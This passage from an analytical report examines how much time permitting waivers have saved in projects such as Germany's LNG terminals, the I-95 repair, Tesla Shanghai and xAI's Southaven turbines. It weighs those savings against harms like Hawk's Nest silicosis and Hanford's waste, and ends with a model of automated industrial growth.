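Past waivers give some idea of how much time a government can save by suspending its rules. The effect of a waiver is rarely easy to isolate, because a government that lifts rules for an urgent project usually also gives it money, equipment and ministers' attention.

### Germany's floating gas terminals

On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build terminals to import LNG. The first opened at Wilhelmshaven on December 17, 293 days later, but the German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed* claims "less than 200 days from planning to commissioning". The lower figure may refer to the jetty, which was built in 194 days, counting from the first pile on May 5, according to Niedersachsen Ports' *Wilhelmshaven*.

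The clearest saving was on the 26-kilometre pipeline that connects the terminal to the gas grid. German media put the usual time for planning and building such a pipeline at six to eight years, according to Tank Terminals' *Germany Begins Building Pipeline from LNG Terminal in Wilhelmshaven to Gas Storage* (2022). The pipeline company, OGE, says in *The route of the WAL at a glance* that it took nine months. OGE applied for approval on April 29 and received it 16 weeks later, on August 19, according to LBEG's approval document, *Planfeststellungsbeschluss und wasserrechtliche Erlaubnisse* (2022). Crews had started work more than a week before the approval. Construction took about five months, so most of the usual six to eight years must go to planning, approval and waiting.

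The LNG Acceleration Act, the German waiver law described earlier, cut the time for the public to inspect plans and object from six weeks to two, according to *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, a law professor's lecture (Holznagel, 2023). Exempting projects from environmental impact assessment and letting crews start before final approval probably saved much more than those four weeks. Under the Act, developers also no longer had to prove that each project was needed, and lawsuits no longer automatically halted work. An environmental group sued over the pipeline, but the court dismissed the case in June 2023, six months after the pipeline opened, according to the law firm CMS (2023).

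The Act can't explain the early start on the jetty. Crews drove the first pile almost four weeks before June 1, when the Act was due to take effect, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour* (2022). The state water agency had allowed construction to begin early, although its officials presumably knew the law was coming.

Much had changed besides the law. A permanent LNG terminal needs storage tanks and a plant on land to turn the liquid back into gas. At Wilhelmshaven, the federal government chartered an existing ship to do both jobs. Niedersachsen Ports extended an existing jetty with nine large concrete parts made elsewhere and towed to the site. Only 30 to 40 people worked there, so the speed didn't come from a large crew.

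Permits were not the only obstacle to the terminal before the war. Planners had identified Wilhelmshaven as a possible site in the 1970s, but the energy company Uniper shelved its plans in 2020 because of market conditions, according to The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022). The loss of Russian gas made the project attractive, and the government rescued Uniper and took it over. Holznagel concludes that political pressure and broad public acceptance mattered more than the Act, so he doesn't consider the Act a blueprint for other projects.

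Later terminals support his view. The same law covered all the terminals below, though lawmakers had to amend it to add Mukran, a port on the Baltic island of Rügen.

| Terminal | Start and end dates | Time | What affected the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelmshaven 1 | Announcement in February 2022 to opening in December 2022 | Under 10 months | Existing jetty and ship, fear of a gas shortage |
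| Mukran | Plan published in February 2023 to regular operation in August 2024 | 18 months | Strong local opposition, a change of site and developer, a 50-kilometre undersea pipeline |
| Wilhelmshaven 2 | Planning to opening in 2025 | 2 years and 6 months | A new jetty standing apart from the shore |
| Stade | Law in force in June 2022 to opening in November 2026 | 4 years and 5 months | A dispute between the operator and the developer |

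On Rügen, about 2,500 people joined the first large protest, and the tourist industry, fishermen and a local mayor opposed the project. Gas supplies had also recovered by then, so the government's warnings of a shortage persuaded fewer people. IRS Aktuell (2025), a German research institute's magazine, is a little harsh in saying that the new "German pace" was nowhere to be seen there. The pipeline's builders say in Oil & Gas Journal's *Gascade finalizes OAL subsea pipeline construction* (2024) that it took 18 months instead of the usual five to six years. COMPRESSORtech2's *Germany brings third floating LNG terminal online* reports that Wilhelmshaven's second terminal also took less than half the usual time. The waiver probably saved time at these sites, but far less than the first terminal suggested.

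The Stade LNG terminal was late despite having the ship, the law and a proven design. The ship arrived in March 2024, and that June the state-owned operator expected the first cargo later in the year, according to Tank Terminals' *Germany's DET Says Stade FSRU to Receive First LNG Cargo* (2024). But the equipment connecting the ship to the shore was unfinished. The operator and the developer blamed each other and terminated their contracts, according to heise online's *LNG terminal in Stade apparently on the brink of collapse*. In November 2025 the operator agreed to finish the work itself, according to Baird Maritime's *DET takes over completion of Stade floating LNG terminal*. Meanwhile, it sent the ship to work in Jordan.

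In 2026, crews overhauled and tested the loading arms, completed the safety documents and practised evacuating the ship, according to *Construction Diary Stade 2026* (2026) by the operator, Deutsche Energy Terminal. The first cargo came on November 2, and Tageblatt's *Jetzt ist es offiziell* (2026) reports that the economy minister opened the terminal two weeks later. Putting a ship already at the dock into service had taken more than two and a half years, and a permitting waiver could not resolve a contract dispute.

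### Interstate 95 in Philadelphia

On June 11, 2023, a petrol tanker caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and brought down part of the motorway. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, expected repairs to take months, but traffic returned after 12 days.

The governor's disaster declaration let the state skip competitive bidding, which can take months on an ordinary bridge. Officials gave the job to a contractor that was already working on the motorway nearby and had a crew and machines there. The federal government promised emergency money, and crews worked around the clock. Even without the declaration, the project would have avoided a long environmental review, because federal rules already treat emergency road repairs as a categorical exclusion.

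The design saved the most time. Engineers filled the gap beneath the bridge with a lightweight gravel made from recycled glass and laid six lanes on top. This closed the road underneath but avoided the wait for new steel beams and a concrete deck. Crews then built the permanent bridge in stages around the traffic, and that work continued into 2024.

A fire also destroyed part of Interstate 85 in Atlanta in March 2017, and crews reopened the road on a permanent replacement after about six weeks. The two structures differed, but the comparison suggests that even an emergency project with money and priority takes weeks to build a conventional bridge. Philadelphia saved months partly by skipping the bidding and partly by opening the road before the new bridge was built. A scenario writer who uses the 12 days as evidence for fast construction should ask whether a power plant or factory has a temporary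 substitute like Philadelphia's gravel. Temporary generators might be one for a data centre.

### Tesla's Shanghai factory

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took almost 18 months, from the company's agreement with the city in July 2018 to the delivery of the first cars, to employees, at the end of 2019. Construction and preparation for production took about 12 of those months, starting with the groundbreaking in January 2019. The well-known figure of 168 days is Tesla's count of working days from the permits to a finished plant. With five-day weeks that is nearly eight months, but Tesla told investors in October 2019 that construction had taken ten months.

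That is still very fast. Tesla's factory in Texas took about 21 months from the start of construction in July 2020 to its opening in April 2022. Its factory near Berlin took about 25 months from the first tree-felling in February 2020. German authorities didn't issue the final permit until March 2022, weeks before the first deliveries, but they had let Tesla build most of the plant under provisional permits.

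China had recently dropped its rule that foreign carmakers needed a local partner, and Shanghai's officials reportedly handled several approvals in parallel. Those changes removed real obstacles, but the city also supplied cleared industrial land, state-owned banks lent the money, and experienced contractors had access to a large local workforce. Tesla was building a car it already made in California, on a simplified production line, and at first brought in important parts from elsewhere. The later factories introduced new production methods and opened during a worldwide shortage of parts.

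Texas has fairly light rules for factories, but its project was only about four months faster than Berlin's and about nine months slower than Shanghai's. If permits explained most of the difference, Texas should have been much closer to Shanghai than to Berlin. This suggests that a known product, ready land and available builders accounted for much of Shanghai's speed, though the evidence is weak because the factories differed in size and the pandemic affected both later projects.

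### Wind and solar permits in Europe

The European Union's emergency regulation of December 2022 on renewable energy permits applied to thousands of projects at once, but the time it saved depended on what had been delaying them. Its three-month limit on permitting solar panels on buildings saved little time in Germany, where most small rooftop systems already needed no building permit.

Onshore wind could benefit more. Under the regulation, Germany let authorities skip a new impact assessment and some wildlife surveys in areas that planners had already studied and set aside for turbines. Approvals rose from about 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 8 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The average permit still took around two years, partly because many of the approved applications had been filed under the old rules.

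The regulation wasn't the only reason approvals rose. A German law from the summer of 2022 had already given renewable energy priority over many competing interests. The government also required the states to set aside more land and raised the maximum price that wind developers could bid in its auctions. Each of these changes would have increased approvals, and they came too close together for their effects to be separated.

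Construction grew more slowly than approvals. Developers in Germany brought about 2.4 gigawatts of onshore turbines into operation in 2022, 3.3 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. After approval, developers still have to win a contract at auction, order turbines, move huge blades along public roads and connect to the grid. These steps usually take around two years, so construction in 2025 should be compared with approvals in 2023. Germany completed about five gigawatts in 2025 for every eight it had approved in 2023. Faster permits probably did lead to more wind farms, but with a long delay and not in proportion to the rise in approvals.

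### The Velvet-Wood uranium mine

The Velvet-Wood mine in Utah was the first project to go through the emergency environmental review procedure, which it passed in 11 days. A company normally waits about four years for a federal permit, according to KUER's *Trump fast-tracked a Utah uranium mine in 11 days* (2026). More than 18 months after the approval, there is no sign that the mine has resumed production.

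The 11-day review was a small part of the permitting process. The owner, Anfield Energy, had filed its plan with state and federal authorities in May 2024, a year before the review (World Nuclear News, *Utah uranium project fast-tracked under US emergency procedures*). It then needed a state construction permit, and broke ground on November 6, 2025, a few weeks after receiving it (World Nuclear News, *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine*).

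The work since then has been mostly physical. Velvet-Wood last produced ore in 1984, and its tunnels are flooded. Workers have had to secure the sloping entrance tunnel with rock bolts and wire mesh, install ventilation and power, and build a plant to treat the water before they pump it out. In June, Anfield Energy (2026) was still promising production by the end of 2026. In late August it announced the first underground blast in about four decades, which required a federal explosives permit. *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades* (Lacostales, 2026) notes that the company didn't repeat its production target.

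By September, Anfield Energy hoped to begin discharging treated water in the second week of November, subject to Utah's approval, according to its *Anfield gets Utah nod for Velvet-Wood water treatment* (2026). Emptying the old workings would then take two to three months, so they would not be dry before January or February 2027. Miners would still have underground work to do before they could extract ore steadily.

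The ore also needs a mill, and Anfield plans to use its own, Shootaring Canyon, which has been idle since 1982. Anfield Energy (2026) told investors in June that it expects Utah to renew the mill's licence by the end of 2026 and hopes to restart the mill in 2027. In August the company was still looking for at least $50 million to refurbish and reopen it, according to Tomesco (2026) in *SW US*.

The but-for method described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much time the waiver saved. Under the ordinary one-year limit for an environmental assessment, a review that began in May 2025 would have ended by May 2026, about six months after the actual groundbreaking. If the federal permit had instead taken the four years that KUER gives as the average, counted from May 2024, work would have begun two and a half years later than it did. The shorter estimate seems more likely because this is an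 old mine whose reopening disturbs only three acres of new ground, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Department approves Utah uranium-vanadium mine to strengthen US mineral security*. Even those six months may not produce uranium any sooner, because a mine ready in summer 2027 would have been early enough if the mill doesn't open until late that year.

The other two early approvals under the emergency, for the Black Butte coal mine and the Utah oil-loading site, also concerned existing operations, so none of the three shows whether a fast review can get a new plant built sooner. A new mine needs much more construction. NexGen Energy expects to spend four years building its Rook I uranium mine in Canada now that it has its approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts at Saskatchewan uranium mine* (2026).

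### When a waiver brings the finish forward

A waiver saves time only if the rule was delaying the critical path. In the fastest cases, four other conditions also held.

The equipment was available in Wilhelmshaven, which had a ship, and in Philadelphia, which had gravel and a contractor nearby. Velvet-Wood had neither a dry mine nor a working mill, so fast approval mainly let its owner start a long list of other jobs.

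Engineers also knew what they were building. This matters more under a waiver, because crews start before the last drawings and approvals are ready, and a late design change means tearing out finished work. Tesla could risk an early start in Shanghai because it had already learned from its mistakes in California.

In Philadelphia, the state had the authority to settle disputes between the parties. It owned the road, hired the contractor and could suspend its own bidding rules. At Stade, two companies split responsibility and disagreed about who had failed to do what. Work resumed only after one of them took over.

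Finally, few people who could have delayed these projects wanted to. Wilhelmshaven's residents largely accepted the terminal, and its opponents couldn't stop construction by suing. Philadelphia's commuters wanted their road back. On Rügen, by contrast, the government had the same legal powers but spent months negotiating, and eventually moved the terminal and changed the developer.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, most of them famous because they went well. Governments also tend to choose easy projects for special treatment. Anfield's chief executive said that Velvet-Wood suited a fast review because it was a former mine with a small footprint. A waiver would probably save less time on an average project than it did in these cases.

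### Hundreds of sites at once

A national build-out would make some of these conditions easier to meet. If companies build the same plant a hundred times, engineers will know the design well, officials can reuse much of the safety analysis, and crews will improve with practice. One law can also give a single authority power over every site.

Spare equipment is harder to provide for many projects at once. The world has only about fifty ships like the one Germany used at Wilhelmshaven, and other countries wanted them too. Philadelphia could borrow a crew from a nearby job on the same motorway, but if a hundred bridges had collapsed that week, most would have had to wait for a crew.

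Suppose a country's specialist crews can finish 20 power plants a year, and its agencies approve 20 a year. If the government approves 200 at once, crews will still finish only 20 in the first year, and output won't rise until the country trains more crews. If the crews had instead been idle half the time because too few projects were approved, the same waiver could have doubled output immediately. The effect of a national waiver therefore depends on how much spare capacity builders have when it begins.

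Leaders also have limited attention. A chancellor can follow one terminal and a governor one bridge, and everyone involved knows that the leader will hear of a delay by evening. No minister can do that for 500 sites. AI could take over much of the routine work, such as tracking deliveries, spotting clashes between contractors and preparing decisions, but it would have the minister's authority only if the government delegated it. At Stade, the project lacked an agreement between two companies, not information about the delay.

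Opposition may also grow, since a town that accepts one emergency terminal may resist a fourth, particularly if the emergency seems to have passed. By June 2025, the Mukran terminal was using less than a tenth of its permitted capacity, which would make it harder to persuade the next town that speed was necessary.

Of these cases, German wind power most resembles a national build-out because it involves many developers, ordinary officials, and a shared supply of turbines and grid connections. Annual approvals there more than tripled in two years, while annual construction roughly doubled in three. A scenario that applies Wilhelmshaven's pace to hundreds of sites must include a source for the extra ships, crews and turbines.

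## Harm from building without review

Most of the waivers described so far caused no known disaster, but other fast projects have left workers with damaged lungs, neighbours with dirty air or taxpayers with a clean-up bill. To judge whether the speed was worth it, an analyst has to value the harm and the months saved in the same units.

### Weighing time against harm

One formula covers both sides:

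net gain = months saved × value of a month − certain costs − added accident probability × cost of an accident

The value of a month is what the project's output in that month is worth minus the cost of producing it, which is usually far less than its revenue. The certain costs are those the shortcut brings even if nothing goes wrong, such as legal fees. The added probability is how much skipping the safeguard raises the chance of harm. If a plant has an 8 per cent chance of a serious accident without a safety review and a 5 per cent chance with one, the added probability is 3 percentage points.

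An estimate of harm should also include a dollar value for deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, based on what people pay to reduce small risks. An analyst who doesn't want to put a dollar value on deaths can list them separately, but leaving them out is equivalent to valuing their prevention at zero.

As a made-up example, suppose skipping a safety review opens a power plant six months sooner, and each month gained is worth $20 million.

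| Item | When it applies | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of earlier output | Always | +$120 million |
| Safety equipment added later | Always | −$20 million |
| Legal fees | Always | −$10 million |
| Deaths, injuries and damage to property nearby | After an accident | −$600 million |
| Repairs | After an accident | −$100 million |
| Ten-month shutdown | After an accident | −$200 million |
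| Three-month halt at ten similar plants while regulators write stricter rules | After an accident | −$600 million |

Without an accident, the shortcut gains $90 million. An accident costs $1,500 million, so the expected gain disappears if the shortcut raises the probability of an accident by 6 percentage points (90 ÷ 1,500).

The company's own break-even point is much higher. If it pays for the repairs, the shutdown and $100 million of the other damage, an accident costs it $400 million, and the shortcut pays off if the probability of an accident is below 22.5 per cent. Between 6 and 22.5 per cent, the company gains from the shortcut but society is worse off.

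A large build-out lowers the accident probability at which society breaks even. If an accident at one of a hundred identical plants halts the other 99 for three months, the halt alone costs $5,940 million, and the break-even probability falls to about 1.3 per cent per plant. Even at 1 per cent each, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the hundred has an accident. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new design in advance, so it is most useful to ask whether its engineers can show that the risk is below the break-even point.

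### Silica dust at Hawk's Nest

In 1930 a contractor for a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide began drilling a three-mile tunnel through a mountain in West Virginia to carry river water to a power station. Much of the rock was almost pure silica, whose dust causes silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The epidemiologist Martin Cherniack told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Martin Cherniack on America’s Worst Industrial Disaster*, that samples from the site contained more than 99 per cent silica, while granite might contain 15 per cent or less.

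Spraying water on the drill keeps much of the dust out of the air, but the Hawks Nest tunnel crews mostly drilled dry to save time. Eyewitnesses said the crews used water only when inspectors visited, according to The Synergist's *The Hawks Nest Tunnel Disaster* (2019). The crews broke through in September 1931, ten weeks ahead of schedule, according to MiningQuiz's *Hawks Nest Disaster*.

The company admitted 109 deaths from the Hawks Nest Tunnel, according to EBSCO. The West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV lists higher estimates of 476 from congressional hearings in 1936, 764 from Cherniack's 1986 study and close to 1,000 from a federal study in 2002. Cherniack estimated that 764 of the 1,213 men who worked underground for at least two months, or nearly two-thirds, died within five years of the tunnel's completion, according to EHS Today's *The Hawk's Nest Tunnel Tragedy* (2014). Company doctors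 often blamed other illnesses, including one they called "tunnelitis", according to WHYY's *Before black lung, The Hawks Nest Tunnel disaster killed hundreds*.

By Cherniack's figure of 764 deaths, about eleven men died for each day the tunnel was ahead of schedule. If each death is valued at $13 million, each of those days would have had to be worth about $140 million in today's money to offset the deaths. That amount would be higher if dry drilling saved less than the full ten weeks. The companies faced 538 lawsuits and settled for $200,000, or about $260 per death.

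A longer review before construction would probably not have saved these men. The state had approved the project, and the crews evidently had the equipment for wet drilling because they used it in front of inspectors. Surprise inspections by officials with the power to stop work would have been more likely to save them.

### Injuries in wartime factories

The historian Andrew Kersten estimates that industrial accidents killed about 88,000 American workers and injured more than 11 million between 1940 and 1945. The average of about 15,000 deaths a year was close to the toll of the late 1930s, although millions more people were working. Injuries rose faster than deaths. In manufacturing, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded about 15 disabling injuries per million hours worked in 1939 and 1940, and about 20 in 1943. At the pre-war rate, manufacturing would have had roughly a quarter fewer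 injuries in 1943.

Suspended rules were probably not the main cause of the injuries. The United States had no general federal law on workplace safety until 1970, so there was little to suspend. Factories hired millions of people with no factory experience and kept them on long shifts. The injury rate was still about 20 in 1946, after the war, when many workers were again new to their jobs. Training and supervision could have helped, but reviewing each factory's plans before construction would have prevented few injuries.

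### Hanford's waste

Construction of the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State began in March 1943, and the first plutonium left for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in February 1945. The works cost about $390 million, or roughly $7 billion in today's money.

In April 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the Hanford clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and take until 2086, according to Exchange Monitor. It had already spent $65 billion. The site's 177 underground tanks hold 55 million gallons of waste, according to *Grouting Hanford tank waste could cost more than $1 billion* (Beaver, 2026). The state regulator, the Washington State Department of Ecology, calculates that the work needed $6.15 billion in 2026.

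These estimates are very uncertain. In 2016 the department expected to pay $107 billion, but by 2019 its range was $323 billion to $677 billion, according to EPA (2025). By the 2019 range, an analyst who had used the 2016 figure as the cost of a bypassed safeguard would have underestimated it by a factor of at least three. The cost depends heavily on how thoroughly the government treats the waste. GAO, the federal audit office, reports that setting the less radioactive waste in grout, a cement-like material, could save up to $210 billion.

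The rush of 1943 explains only part of the cleanup cost, because Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s and most of its waste dates from after the war. Wartime crews built 64 of the 177 tanks, which engineers regarded as temporary storage. Secrecy kept the public from objecting, and for decades the government body that wanted the plutonium also judged whether making it was safe. Engineers knew the waste was dangerous but knew less about how it would move through the soil.

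A review in 1943 probably would not have stopped the project, because American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A review in 1946 could have required better tanks and less dumping into the ground. During the war, saving a month may have justified almost any later clean-up cost, but the government kept using the wartime shortcuts for decades afterwards. Discounting also makes such harm easy to accept, because at 3 per cent a year, a planner in 1943 would have valued a dollar of clean-up due 80 years later at about nine cents.

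### Turkey's building amnesties

In May 2018, weeks before a general election, Turkey's parliament let owners legalise buildings that had no permit or broke the terms of one. Owners paid a fee and described the building themselves. The law made them responsible for the building's earthquake resistance and did not require an engineer to check it. Earlier governments had passed similar amnesties for decades.

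On February 6, 2023, two large earthquakes killed more than 53,000 people in Turkey and thousands more in Syria. The Turkish government put the total cost at about $104 billion. An official of the country's chamber of city planners told the BBC that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected area had received amnesties.

That figure doesn't show how many of those buildings collapsed. Many buildings with valid permits also collapsed, and in some places the ground shook harder than the building code had assumed. The town of Erzin, near some of the worst destruction, had no deaths. Its mayor credited his refusal to allow illegal building, while geologists credited firmer ground. But if the amnesties caused even one in twenty of the deaths, that would be more than 2,600 people.

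Turkey's amnesties legalized buildings that already stood, so they didn't directly speed up construction. They spared owners the cost of strengthening or demolishing the buildings and gave builders reason to expect another amnesty later. The government had some reason to grant them, since it could not realistically evict millions of households, and legal status helped those households get water and electricity. It could have granted that status while requiring an engineer to inspect the most dangerous buildings. Turkey already had a modern earthquake code, so weak enforcement was more to blame for the unsafe buildings than ignorance of how to build safely.

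This kind of harm can stay hidden for years. A building that would fall only in an earthquake with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 90 per cent chance of still standing after a decade. A government that waived structural checks could therefore point to a good safety record while thousands of weak buildings went up.

### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, has built two data centres in Memphis and powered them with gas turbines mounted on trailers. It began converting a former factory into the first in June 2024, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. The site was operating by September 1. The company applied for an air permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it that July. Before then it had run as many as 35 turbines without permits, according to TIME.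 The county health department called them exempt but, as Pallone notes, did not explain which exemption applied.

For the second data centre, the company put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permit because they were on trailers and would each stay less than a year. The turbines in the dispute weigh more than 200,000 pounds each, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

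The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the turbines' arrival dates. The first came on August 1, 2025. The company had 18 by the end of that month, 27 by early January and 69 by mid-July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the company added turbines without telling the state in advance.

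xAI's permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines took about seven months and arrived on March 11, 2026. If a permit for the first temporary turbines would have taken as long, the exemption for temporary turbines saved about seven months. After March, xAI was still waiting for some of the permanent plant's equipment, and it brought in another 42 temporary turbines. None of those 42 had the catalytic controls that 14 of the first 27 used to remove nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. xAI was by then using the exemption to get around an equipment backlog, with turbines that might not have met a permit's limits.

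The temporary turbines could be much dirtier than the permanent ones. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the first 27 could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The proposed permit for the 41 permanent turbines allowed nearly 20 tons of fine particles, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). Both groups represent the plaintiffs suing xAI. The figures are maximums, so actual emissions may be lower.

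Measurements near the first data centre suggest milder effects. According to Batbaatar and colleagues in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers modelled the turbines' emissions and estimated that fine particles nearby would rise by about 1 per cent. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles, and two days of monitoring broadly matched the model. A University of Tennessee analysis for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3 per cent, but peaks close to the site had risen by 79 per cent. These results could both be right, since they concern different pollutants and an average can change little even when some days are much worse. Neither is much evidence of the effects at Southaven, where the turbine fleet was far larger.

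A study commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center estimated health damages from the permanent Southaven turbines at $30 million to $44 million a year. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health researchers put the damages from a data-centre project in Northern Virginia at $53 million to $99 million, mostly from 3.4 to 6.5 extra deaths a year. At a similar cost per death, the Southaven estimate would correspond to two or three deaths a year. If harm rises in proportion to fine-particle emissions, the first 27 temporary turbines could have caused nine times as much damage as the permanent ones, or $270 million to $400 million a year at full output.

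The potential gain from building quickly was even larger. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* quotes an industry estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, the 495 megawatts that the lawsuit attributes to the first 27 turbines could support more than $400 million of revenue a month. The plaintiffs seek penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum would be under $4 million a month if the whole plant counts as one violation, or about $100 million if each turbine counts separately.

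Revenue overstates the gain because computer chips and staff cost so much. These figures explain why a company might take the legal risk, but they don't justify running the turbines without pollution controls. The company could have kept much of the speed by renting more turbines with catalytic controls, if suppliers had them. The company received the revenue, while people living half a mile away were exposed to the exhaust and a constant drone. Gaffney reports that a $7 million sound wall did little to block the noise.

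The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. In June the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and that the military relied on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The court refused on October 19. On October 30 it also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties.

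State officials take the opposite view of the law and declared in a July 2026 order that xAI broke no Mississippi air-permit rule. The order sets retirement dates running to July 2027 and lets 13 turbines, all with catalytic controls, stay beyond the original one-year limit. xAI says it is removing the temporary turbines as permanent power becomes available and is spending millions on noise control. It had removed 11 by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). By December the second data centre was also connected to TVA's grid, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*.

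An ordinary air permit would probably have prevented much of the pollution in Southaven by requiring better controls, though not the noise. Mississippi continued to exempt portable turbines even after EPA stated in a January 2026 rule that it regulates them as stationary sources, which normally need permits. Construction also moved faster than the lawsuit. Between the filing in April and the ruling in October, the company almost doubled the number of turbines, from 37 to 69, and then began to remove them.

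### When delay does the harm

Reviews can also cause deaths if they keep a dirtier plant running. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed about 1,600 American deaths in 2020 to fine particles from coal power, or roughly two per terawatt-hour generated. The wind farms that supply the SunZia line, described earlier, have a capacity of about 3,500 megawatts and might produce 12 terawatt-hours a year. If all of that power replaced coal at the 2020 death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 24 deaths. The real figure is probably lower because some of the power would replace gas, which is cleaner, but a review that took years would still need to prevent considerable harm to be justified.

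The formula can include these deaths in the value of a month. Suppose the power plant in the earlier example replaces a coal plant whose pollution kills one person a month. Each month is then worth $33 million instead of $20 million, and the gain without an accident rises from $90 million to $168 million. The cost of an accident also rises, to $2,020 million, because coal plants would keep running while the new plant and its ten sister plants were shut. The break-even probability rises from 6 per cent to about 8 per cent.

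This only works if the old plant closes, and federal orders have kept the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. xAI's turbines supplied a new data centre, so they increased the amount of gas burned. Similarly, opening a vaccine factory three months early in an epidemic could save thousands of lives if the vaccine has passed its trials, but has little value otherwise.

### Construction by robots

Robots would remove most of the harm that fell on workers. A machine can't get silicosis from drilling through silica, but dust that leaves the tunnel and exhaust from a gas turbine can still reach people nearby. Robots would have prevented nearly all the deaths at Hawk's Nest but hardly any of the harm at Hanford or Southaven. In Turkey, robots following an unsafe design would have built the same unsafe flats in less time.

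If half of the $600 million in deaths, injuries and damage in the first example fell on workers, removing the workers would raise the break-even probability from 6 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Most of the accident's cost would remain, because the shutdowns, repairs and harm to neighbours don't depend on who built the plant.

Faster construction would also make review a larger share of a project's schedule. A six-month review takes up a fifth of the schedule when construction takes two years, but half if robots finish building in six months. Pressure to waive the review would grow, even though the danger to neighbours would be the same.

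A site without workers also has fewer witnesses. At Hawk's Nest, people at the site could describe what happened when the inspectors left. Robots could provide better evidence by recording every weld and dust reading, as long as inspectors could see the records and the builder couldn't alter them. But robots could also repeat the same software error at every site, making accidents at identical plants more likely to happen together.

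## How fast industry could grow if only physics limited it

If robots could do all the work, the speed of a build-out would depend on how quickly factories and power plants could be used to build more factories and power plants. In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government statistics to estimate that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its physical output every 1.2 years. The estimate includes time for construction but none for permits, so one can add a waiting period to his model to see how much institutional delay would slow such an economy.

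### What the tables record

An *input-output table* lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. The tables are in dollars but are detailed enough to track physical quantities fairly closely. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

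The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and statisticians then need years to assemble the tables. The latest full set therefore covers 2017, as Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

### From the tables to a growth rate

Suppose an automated industry makes everything it needs, including its own robots, and produces goods worth $100 million a year. It uses $40 million of those goods as materials and power and $10 million to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $50 million for expansion. If producing $100 million a year takes $80 million of factories and machines, the industry can grow at 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% a year.

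This growth rate is continuous because new factories immediately help build the next ones. At a growth rate of g, output multiplies by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718, and doubles in 0.693 ÷ g years. The invented industry's output would double in about 1.1 years.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 sectors at once. Steelworks need machines and machine makers need steel, so no sector can expand for long without the others. For each sector's product, the model requires that

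output = goods used up by all sectors + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital that all sectors need

One mix of industries lets every sector grow together at the highest possible rate, called the *von Neumann growth rate*. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent, and construction 20 per cent instead of 5.

Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because a new factory is of little use without workers. Americans also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, so little is left for expansion. In Binder's model, robots and computers make up for the shortage of workers, and they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would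 greatly raise growth, even without automating research.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds the constraints one at a time. The rates below are for factories that run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
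| Higher cost of mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The 0.59 is a maximum for this technology, reached only if machine owners reinvest everything. The result isn't specific to the United States. Using less detailed data for other rich countries, and assuming free labour and today's working hours, Binder gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, against 0.54 for the United States. He sets aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because their data have problems.

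### The lags in the model

Binder assumes that equipment takes an average of one month to become productive and structures take six. The lag for a building is about half its construction time, because builders commit materials gradually from the start of the project to the end. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to about a year of construction.

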